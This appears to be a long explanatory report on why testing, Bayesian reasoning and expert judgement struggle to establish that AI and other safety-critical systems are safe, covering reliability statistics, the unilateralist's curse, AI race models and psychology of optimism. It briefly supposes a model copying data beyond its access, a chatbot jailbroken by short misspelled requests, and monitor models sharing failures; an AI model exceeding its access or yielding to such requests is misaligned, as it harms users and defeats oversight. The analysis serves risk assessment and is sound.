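An observer who already strongly believes a system is safe needs less testing to become confident in it, but only because most of that confidence comes from the starting belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone tests a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of running for a million more without one. Under one starting belief that leads to this conclusion, the program's chance of running for a million hours without a failure was already about 46% before the test, so the 1,000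 hours added only about four percentage points.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that if a system had a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

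Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system acts rarely and a tester can run each action quickly, a feasible amount of testing may be enough. Under favourable assumptions, a system that acts once a month would need only 16 days of testing. Language models resemble this exception in one respect, because a developer can run many copies faster than users would. But Butler and Finelli note that testers also have to decide whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. This seriously limits the testing of AI systems whose harmful outputs are hard to recognise.

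Fixing the faults that testing reveals doesn't avoid the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command and control program whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much total testing. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so testers remove them early and then wait longer for each new fault, whose removal improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

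A good track record with earlier products helps only a little. If an observer initially knows nothing about how often a development method produces a sufficiently safe system, and the method has then succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the next system isn't safe enough. Littlewood and Strigini think this estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the next project is like the previous ones.

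### Stating only part of a belief

Few people could justify a full prior distribution, such as Beta(1, 999), because it assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its engineering target." Many distributions fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after the test.

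Call the engineering target e, the prior confidence that the system meets it c, and the highest acceptable failure rate p, which is above e. After n clean trials, the lowest confidence in an acceptable failure rate is:

c(1 − e)ⁿ / [c(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst distribution puts all the doubt just above the acceptable rate, because a clean record is hardly enough to distinguish a car that is slightly too dangerous from one that is just safe enough. A car that crashes every week would be quickly ruled out.

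Take p to be the human death rate used by Kalra and Paddock, and the target to be a hundred times lower. The formula then gives these distances for reaching 95% confidence:

| Confidence before road testing | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 476 million |
| 50% | about 273 million |
| 90% | about 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Someone who was 95% confident beforehand needs no road test, so the conclusion still depends on the prior belief. The method's advantage is that it states this belief as a single number, which others can challenge. Zhao and colleagues say the number should be the fraction of earlier systems passing similar checks that proved free of safety faults after long use. A maker of simple braking controllers might be able to calculate this fraction, but a developer of a new kind of AI model has few similar systems to count. If the developer's prior confidence of 90%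 is too optimistic, the conclusion will be too.

The least favourable distribution also depends on which measure the assessor cares about. Putting all the doubt just above the human death rate gives the lowest confidence that a car is safe enough, but then even an unacceptable car is barely worse than a human driver. An assessor worried about the expected number of deaths would need a different worst case. Zhao and colleagues warn that people who confuse such measures can think they are being cautious when they are being optimistic.

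Poor records can have the same effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's driving software. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor twice intervenes needlessly and twice fails to intervene when it should. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even using such data in a deliberately conservative way can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Better records may be hard to get, since a safe outcome after the monitor brakes doesn't prove that braking was necessary.

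### Trials that are worth less than they seem

All these calculations become too optimistic when trials resemble each other. Suppose a developer tests three million prompts that a program generated by changing the names and dates in 3,000 templates. If the model reacts the same way to every version of a template, the developer has in effect run only 3,000 trials, and the upper bound is one in a thousand instead of one in a million. Most real tests fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme, and the developer may not know where. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests that may be correlated, so that an assessor doesn't have to assume independence.

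When an AI developer retrains a model, gives it a new tool or rewrites its instructions, the earlier record covers only the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. The only way they see to gain high confidence in the repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards.

The old record can still be useful. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while its driving software changes, if a simple safety system that doesn't change catches most of the errors. They also extend their method to cases where an assessor has reason to believe that a change made the system safer. Extrapolating from the falling rate at which human drivers have to take over from the software is popular and can help with planning, but they don't think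 it can support a safety claim directly.

Finally, users may do things that the testers didn't. A program that works well at one site can fail often at another. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how stressful an environment is for software, so that results from one environment could predict performance in another. Engineers who load a bridge beyond its normal traffic can expect it to hold under less, but software that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one, because its failures depend on particular combinations of inputs. For example, a chatbot that refuses a long, deceptive request for help with a crime may agree to a short one with an odd spelling.

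A gradual release limits the damage from these problems. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has completed a million uses without failure has a 91% chance of completing the next 100,000 without failure, but only a 9% chance of completing the next ten million. A developer could therefore increase use in small steps as the record grows. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work that combines such a policy for driverless cars with conservative Bayesian inference. Gradual release works better for crashes, which people report the same day, than for harms that take years to appear.

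### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some safety claims rest on an argument instead of a record. A physicist can calculate that an experiment is almost certainly harmless without running it a billion times. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. The full probability is:

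P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and only a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. Multiplied together, these give a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

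The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2% of drug administrations. Experts still give far smaller probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford institute of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

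Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw might just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But an estimate of one in a billion leaves hardly any room below it, so almost any correction raises it. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the harder term to estimate. Many flawed papers have correct conclusions, and retraction rates don't show how often a mistake hides a catastrophe. A reader has to fall back on what they would have believed without the argument, which is again a prior belief.

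The correction matters less when the estimated risk is higher, but it can still affect an AI safety case. If a developer calculates a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and a 2% chance of harm if it is, the total chance of harm is about 11 in 10,000. A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

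### What design can add

Littlewood and Strigini don't deny that very reliable systems exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large failure in January 1990. But it is hard to know in advance that a system is this reliable. Engineers can sometimes reason from a system's design to justify stronger claims about its reliability than its test record supports. For example, they estimated the risks of nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle by combining the failure rates of parts.

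Redundancy is the most attractive case because multiplying small failure probabilities gives a much smaller one. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on each output. If each program fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system's chance of failure is about one in 100 million per hour. Without the independence assumption, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

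In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs each, and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones. When one language model monitors another, both may likewise fail on the same inputs.

Designers can also avoid needing extreme reliability from any one program. Guidelines for British nuclear plants did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, testers could support a claim of one failure in 10,000 with about 30,000 demands without a failure. A plant that needs more safety can add a separate mechanism of a different kind. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car could have a simple system for bringing it to a safe stop. This system would not use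 machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods.

Formal proof goes further because it can cover every possible input. But it applies to a written description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave something out. A developer might prove that the computer running a dangerous test has no connection to the internet, but the proof won't help if someone later plugs in a cable that isn't in the description. It is much less clear what a developer would have to prove to show that a chatbot "causes no serious harm".

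Littlewood and Strigini suggest allowing for such gaps cautiously, by estimating the chance that the assumptions are false and counting every such case as a failure. An engineer who sees a 1% chance of an unrecorded cable then can't claim a failure probability below 1%, however good the proof is. The engineer can go and look for the cable, but if the assumption is that two AI models won't make the same rare mistake, it may take more testing than is practical to find out whether a 1% estimate was too low.

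## How optimism enters safety beliefs: a selection model and the experiments

When testing can't settle how dangerous a system is, much of a developer's judgement comes from what they believed beforehand. Psychologists have looked for biases that would make such beliefs too optimistic, but the developers who go ahead with a risky project can be too optimistic as a group even if none of them is biased.

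### The lowest of five estimates

Suppose five developers could each build the same system, which has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. They estimate the risk separately, without a bias towards high or low estimates. The standard deviation of their estimates is about half an order of magnitude, so roughly two-thirds of such estimates fall between 1.6% and 16%. The developer with the lowest estimate builds the system.

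The lowest of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean. Since 10^(0.5 × 1.163) is about 3.8, the lowest estimate is typically 3.8 times too low, and the developer who builds the system thinks the risk is about 1.3%. This selection of optimists gets stronger as more developers are able to go ahead.

| Developers able to build the system | Typical lowest estimate of a 5% risk |
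|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.6% |

The example is a version of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Each wants to act only if the action does more good than harm, but judges its value with some random error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, one person acting alone will wrongly judge it positive 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

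One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants became one of the country's most hated pests.

Being calibrated on her own evidence doesn't protect a developer from the curse. Even if 1.3% of all the systems she rates at 1.3% go on to cause serious harm, the share will be higher among those that four other developers also examined and thought more dangerous. She can correct for this, as a careful bidder at an auction does, by asking what the risk would be if everyone else's estimate were higher than hers. To do so, she needs to know roughly how many others could have gone ahead and how much their estimates vary. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two people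 should each act only if their estimate of the action's value is above zero by 0.54 standard deviations of the error. With four people, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation.

The five-developer example probably overstates the effect in AI, where several companies build similar systems. If the three most optimistic of the five go ahead, their estimates are typically 1.9 times too low. The effect is also smaller if the developers share some errors. If shared errors account for half the variance in their estimates, the lowest estimate is typically about 2.6 times too low, although those errors could make all five estimates too high or too low together. A developer may also go ahead because she expects unusually large benefits, even if her view of the risk is ordinary.

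### Sharing estimates

Suppose each of the five developers would build the system only if she thought the risk was below 2%. Each has about a 21% chance of getting an estimate that low, and the chance that at least one of the five does is about 70%. If they averaged their estimates on a logarithmic scale and all acted on the result, the chance of an estimate below 2% would fall to about 4%.

Bostrom and colleagues call sharing data and reasoning a first line of defence, but note that it can be slow and costly, and that people often still disagree after seeing the same facts. AI companies publish some of their safety research and hire each other's staff, which should bring their estimates closer together, but they keep a lot of information from competitors.

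Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often handle the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of development exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. In his example of research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, scientists answered criticism by pointing to internal reviews and to reviewers with similar priorities, but those checks had been designed for ordinary research risks.

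*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record doesn't support the theory. Bostrom and colleagues also raise this objection, noting that a lot of progress came from people who ignored the majority, and that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues. They reply that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse helped to offset that hostility. But the objection is about whether acting alone does good, and an entrepreneur can benefit society despite having badly underestimated the chance of failure.

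Pooling estimates among AI developers also leaves out people who thought the technology too dangerous to work on. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem with a vote among those able to act, since some people lack the ability only because they chose not to acquire it.

Selection also works in the other direction, because some people join AI laboratories out of fear of the technology and a wish to make it safer. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI and presented their new company as one focused on safety. Surveys also show that many AI researchers take very bad outcomes seriously. But a laboratory's safety judgement depends on who decides whether to release a model. A laboratory could hire many worried researchers and still have the most optimistic person in charge, or the most worried researchers could resign.

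Selection and bias need different remedies. Training each developer to reason better wouldn't remove the effect of selection, because the developers in the example already reason without bias. An outside reviewer who played no part in the decision to build could help even if her errors are as large as the developer's, because her estimate will typically be around the true 5%. That advantage disappears if the developer asks several reviewers and uses the most favourable estimate.

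### Teams that accept the risk

A company might also release a dangerous system while knowing exactly how dangerous it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

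Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster equal to ε/n, because the team has a one in n chance of winning. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

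s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en

When µ and the enmity e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero for two teams and 60% for five. If the teams instead know their own capabilities, the chance at full enmity is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, and at these settings it stays the same if they also know each other's.

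The percentages depend on simple assumptions and aren't forecasts. But the model does show that better calibration may not make anyone safer, because every team already knows the risk and takes it rather than let a rival win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and making agreements, none of which requires anyone to change their estimate of the danger. The model also complicates the advice to share information, because sharing safety estimates weakens the unilateralist's curse, but sharing information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

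Because of this, a company's decision to release a model is weaker evidence of its safety judgement than it appears. The company may believe the risk is 1%, or it may believe the risk is 10% and that a competitor would do worse. In the selection model, competition does not affect what the teams believe. But people facing competition might also persuade themselves that the risk is lower than it is, and psychologists have tried to measure this kind of effect.

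### Good news and bad news

Even with feedback, a developer will stay too optimistic if she learns more from good news than from bad. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, tested 19 people for this bias. They estimated their own chances of experiencing 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate they saw the event's average rate among people like them, and in a second session they estimated all 80 again.

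For example, someone who had put her risk of cancer at 40% and then saw an average of 30% might lower her estimate to 31%. Someone who had started at 10% and saw the same average might raise his only to 14%. The researchers measured how strongly the size of the initial error predicted the size of the change, and found a slope of 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad. For an estimate that was 20 points off, that means a change of roughly 14 points after good news and 7 after bad. The slope was steeper for good news in all 19 participants, even though they remembered the bad news just as well.

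Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that the result is a statistical artefact. One problem is that a participant's own risk can differ from the average. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of a disease is 40% but hers is only 20%, because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the average is 30%. The original method counts this as bad news, because 30% is higher than her own estimate. But the average is lower than she thought, so she should lower her own estimate too. If she still believes her odds are the same fraction of the average odds, her new estimate should be about 14%. The original method would treat this correct adjustment as a failure to learn from bad news. Shah and colleagues compared how people changed their estimates with what Bayes' rule requires, and found no evidence of optimistic updating in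 five experiments.

The dispute has continued. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the critics' methods were flawed and that the bias appears for both positive and negative events. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, a 2017 experiment with 27 people, participants also changed their estimates less after bad news than after good news. The difference was moderate, about half a standard deviation, and Bayes' rule would have produced the opposite pattern.

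Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, then tried the task with neutral events, where neither direction counts as good news. In three preregistered studies with 300 people in all, they still found an asymmetry, which optimism couldn't have caused. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, asked 100 people about events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks and found no asymmetry. They hadn't preregistered this study.

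They also reanalysed the data from four experiments by Burton and colleagues and concluded that these showed no bias, but the results in their own table are weak grounds for saying that the asymmetry isn't there. For the 500 participants together, three methods of analysis gave p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and another gave 0.001.

Other researchers haven't settled whether people give more weight to good news than to bad. In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy participants changed their estimates for negative events by 12.5 points after good news and 8.0 after bad. For positive events, they changed them by 7.8 points after either. The first study in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* found no significant difference, with 43% of participants giving more weight to good news and 48% to bad. Batmanov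 and Grigoryeva, writing for the Institute for Replication, call the evidence mixed for information that bears on people's self-image. The 2011 result alone doesn't justify assuming that AI developers discount bad news.

### Taking a side

There is better evidence that people interpret the same facts differently once they have a side. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the documents from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Both predicted what a judge would award, earning a small payment if they were accurate, and then tried to negotiate a settlement.

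Pairs who learned their roles before reading the documents made predictions of the award that differed by about $18,500 on average, and 28% of them failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading the documents and making their predictions, the gap was about $7,000 and only 6% failed to settle. This second group had no side to favour when they predicted the award, so the much larger gap in the first group must have come largely from having a side.

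The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) examines international debating competitions, which assign speakers to a side at random. The debaters became more confident in their assigned side and shifted their beliefs about relevant facts towards it. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of debate and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

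The lawsuit study is the closest of these experiments to the position of an AI developer, who usually knows which conclusion the company would prefer before the test results arrive. Unlike the study's participants, developers choose their employer and don't always argue against an opponent. The effect can also lead a reviewer whose job is to find faults to overestimate the danger, just as it can lead auditors to go easy on a paying client's accounts. A motive on one side doesn't show that the other side is accurate.

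In later work on the same lawsuit, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tried to reduce the bias by explaining it to participants, which didn't help. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case reduced the average gap from about $22,000 to about $5,000, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. A safety team could similarly list the defeaters in its own safety case before deciding how likely harm is. The exercise would probably help less if the team knew that a long list would delay the release.

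### Wanting an outcome and dreading it

It has been surprisingly hard to demonstrate that people overestimate the chances of what they want. A correlation between hope and expectation doesn't show which causes which, because people may, for example, root for a team because they think it will win. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the experiments that tried to isolate the effect of desire and found only limited evidence for it. The paper also discusses ways desire could make people more pessimistic.

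Later experiments have strengthened the case for this bias, according to *Not by desire alone*, which attributes part of it to people's tendency to keep their beliefs consistent. Krizan and Windschitl, in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, report that desire affects yes-or-no predictions differently from probability judgements. People who have watched most of a close contest and come to prefer one side favour it more when asked who will win than when asked how likely it is to win. So a team that asks "Is this model safe?" may get a more wishful answer than one that asks for the probability of serious harm.

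Frequent feedback does not always reduce wishful thinking. Massey and colleagues (2011) collected American football fans' predictions every week through a season and paid them for accuracy. Although the fans learned the results within days, they were as optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. The researchers suggest that experience can improve people's resolution (their ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones) while also giving them reasons for the predictions they would like to make. If the same is true of AI developers, faster feedback on safety could improve their resolution but still leave their risk estimates too low.

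Fear can also produce wishful thinking. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people had to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. People were less likely to identify the threatening patterns correctly. The effect was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous, and it disappeared when the patterns signalled a gain. Paying people to be accurate helped only when more effort could reduce the ambiguity.

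This weakens the argument that a laboratory is protected from optimism because it employs people who fear the technology. Someone who dreads an AI disaster has a reason to read an unclear test result as reassuring. But a participant about to get a shock can't prevent it and can only try to feel better, whereas a researcher who reports a dangerous result may be able to delay the release, which gives her a good reason to see the result accurately.

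### Lucky escapes

A near miss is useful feedback because it reveals a danger without the harm, but people may see it as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People judged the manager much more favourably after the lucky escape than after the failure. The participants in this research included NASA personnel as well as students.

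In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a storm was forecast. Those who learned that rovers had come through similar storms undamaged were more willing to keep driving, even though everyone had the same information about the probability of damage. Near misses seem to make a given probability of damage feel less dangerous.

Near misses don't always have this effect. In later studies, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguished a disaster that didn't happen from one that almost happened. People who saw signs of how close the disaster had come tended to be more careful. The same research group did much of this work, so independent replications would make it more convincing.

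Suppose an engineer happens to open a log file and finds that a model has been copying data it shouldn't have access to. The company could conclude that its oversight works, because somebody caught the model, or that the model would have continued if the engineer hadn't opened the file. METR's reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol raises a similar question, since it rested partly on OpenAI having noticed the model's faults. The reassurance is reasonable if systematic monitoring found those faults, but much weaker if people found them by chance.

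### Biases proposed for AI developers

In 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases that he expected to distort judgements about AI risk. He intended it for a research agenda on AI and human survival, but left it out because a prospective co-author worried that AI researchers wouldn't know the psychology. He published it years later. Many well-known psychology findings had failed to replicate, so Critch tried to pick ones that had held up.

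One was the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their influence over events, for which Critch cites a meta-analysis of 53 experiments. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) later found that people overestimate their control when they have little, but underestimate it when they have a lot. The bias would therefore be most worrying with an AI system that developers can hardly control.

Critch also expected escalation of commitment, in which people put more effort into a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. There is a lot of evidence for this effect, including experiments on software projects that Keil and colleagues (2000) ran in three countries. It could explain why a team keeps trying to repair an unsafe design instead of starting again. It is less clear that it would change the team's estimate of the danger, since people can carry on with a project they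 know is going badly.

Mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar, has also held up. Critch cites a meta-analysis of 208 experiments, and a later one by Montoya and colleagues (2017) found that liking rises with exposure and eventually falls again. But these experiments mostly measured how much people liked words, pictures and similar items. A developer who has grown fond of a model may still judge its risks accurately, and working with it every day also reveals its faults.

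Optimism bias is the least well established of the four. Critch was referring to the finding that people think they are less likely than their peers to suffer misfortunes such as divorce or cancer. Shah and colleagues note that recent work has questioned how much of this research demonstrates optimism. Critch also mentioned scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond similarly to harms of very different sizes, but acknowledged that it could lead people to overestimate risks as well as underestimate them.

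A reader replied that Critch had left out the most important bias, motivated reasoning, which is especially strong when the right answer is hard to check. The lawsuit and pattern experiments support this view better than they support most of Critch's list. In the lawsuit experiment, people with opposing interests drew different conclusions from the same documents. In the pattern experiments, ambiguity made the bias worse. Opposing interests and ambiguity are both common in AI safety work. The football results suggest that the bias can also persist when the answer is easy to check, so ambiguity can't fully explain it.

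### From volunteers to AI developers

Most of the people in these experiments were students or other volunteers, and a wrong answer cost them a few dollars at most. The football fans, debaters and NASA personnel are partial exceptions, but none of the experiments measured AI developers. Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. Developers have more reason than students to get the answer right, but they may also have careers, company shares and years of work that depend on a favourable answer.

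Developers also make different kinds of estimates from the participants in these experiments. In Garrett and Sharot's study of neutral events, participants could enter only numbers between 3% and 77%, and the true rates ranged from 10% to 70%. A developer may have to decide whether the risk of a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million, and nobody knows whether the same biases apply to such small probabilities, or how strongly. A gap of $18,500 between two sides in a lawsuit doesn't provide a correction factor for such an estimate. Companies also make these decisions in groups, whose members may challenge an optimistic colleague or defer to them.

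An AI company could at least run the lawsuit experiment on its own staff. It would randomly assign some of them to argue for releasing a model and others to argue against, before any of them read the test results. After reading the results, everyone would estimate the probability of serious harm. A control group would learn their roles only after giving their estimates. If the two sides disagreed more when they knew their roles in advance, the company would know how much its staff's estimates depend on the side they are on, but not which side was closer to the truth.

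## Experts whose estimates could later be checked

Some professionals, unlike most of the volunteers in these experiments, make numerical estimates about real events as part of their work and later find out what happened. If feedback makes judgement reliable, the professionals who get the most feedback should be the best calibrated.

### Rain, pneumonia and blackjack

The US National Weather Service has given the public a probability of rain since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that its forecasters could produce these probabilities reliably. In results they published that year for about 17,500 Chicago forecasts, rain fell about as often as the forecasters had said at almost every level of probability. Forecasters also did well with temperature ranges. In an experiment described in *Credible Interval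 Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974), they gave ranges they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the day's highest or lowest temperature. About 45% of the 50% ranges and about 73% of the 75% ranges contained it.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, think weather forecasters work in close to ideal conditions. Forecasters have a lot of data, including the output of statistical models, and plenty of practice at expressing their uncertainty as a number. They also learn quickly whether it rained, and they can't distort that feedback by changing the weather.

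Physicians did much worse in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981). The physicians estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough, and X-rays later showed who had it. Of the patients they gave an almost 90% chance of pneumonia, fewer than 20% had it.

These physicians were too pessimistic, possibly because missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than treating a patient who doesn't have it. Everyday practice may not correct the error, because a physician who prescribes antibiotics for a harmless cough and sees it go away can easily conclude that the patient had pneumonia.

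Feedback doesn't help people who ignore it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in a study that Wright and colleagues describe, they were no better calibrated than other people about how often certain hands occur. The researchers thought the dealers had no motive to pay attention. Expert bridge players, who have to judge their chances to bid, were well calibrated. An AI company that collects reports of its models' failures may likewise learn little about its judgement unless somebody compares the reports with the company's earlier predictions.

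### Forecasts over months and decades

Training can improve forecasts. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led a team in a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, most of which they could check within months. According to *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues, 2016), less than an hour of training in probability improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group. That would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188, a modest gain from a short training session.

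The tournament also identified "superforecasters", a small group who did much better than the rest. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of research on expert estimates of accident risk, Rae and Alexander (2017) caution that the superforecasters may simply have known more about politics and current affairs. If so, their skill might not help with questions about dikes or AI models.

Longer forecasts are harder to study because researchers have to wait for the answers. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on topics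 where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts. The study was small and the forecasters had little time to think, so Tetlock and colleagues present it as a starting point for further work.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe how people misjudge risks that build up over time. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% in every year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one war in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Averaging the yearly figures would wrongly give 1%, and adding them would wrongly give 100%.

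Even when experts' estimates can be checked, the outcome may not show who judged better. In October 2005, researchers asked experts how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that public health experts generally said about 10%, while a group of technology experts gave higher figures. The virus didn't start spreading this way, but that one outcome favours an estimate of 10% over one of 50% by less than two to one.

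### Seven engineers and one embankment

Engineers often judge the chance of failures that they rarely see. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study by Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) of seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialise in soil and rock. The engineers predicted the height at which a test embankment would make the clay beneath it give way, and each added a range that they judged to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it.

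If the engineers had been calibrated and their errors independent, all seven would have missed only once in 128 such studies. But they were all predicting the same event, so if the clay had some unusual property that nobody could have known about, it would have misled them all. The result is therefore much weaker evidence of overconfidence than seven misses on seven different embankments would be. The engineer Gregory Baecher uses the same forecasts to illustrate the "wisdom of the crowd" in a lecture printed in Baecher and Bonaparte (2019), *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture*. Errors in different directions can partly cancel in an average, even when every individual range is too narrow.

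Slovic and colleagues also tested whether people notice gaps in an analysis, using a fault tree (a diagram of the ways something can fail) for a car that won't start. People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Their "other" category should have risen to 46.8% to include the missing causes, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the omissions.

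The mechanics knew about ignition faults but didn't allow for them when the diagram left them out. A lack of experience can't explain this, because mechanics get plenty of feedback on cars that won't start. An AI developer who reads a safety case could similarly underestimate a danger she knows about because the document doesn't list it. She might do better if she wrote down the ways the model could cause harm before reading it.

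### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. He reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

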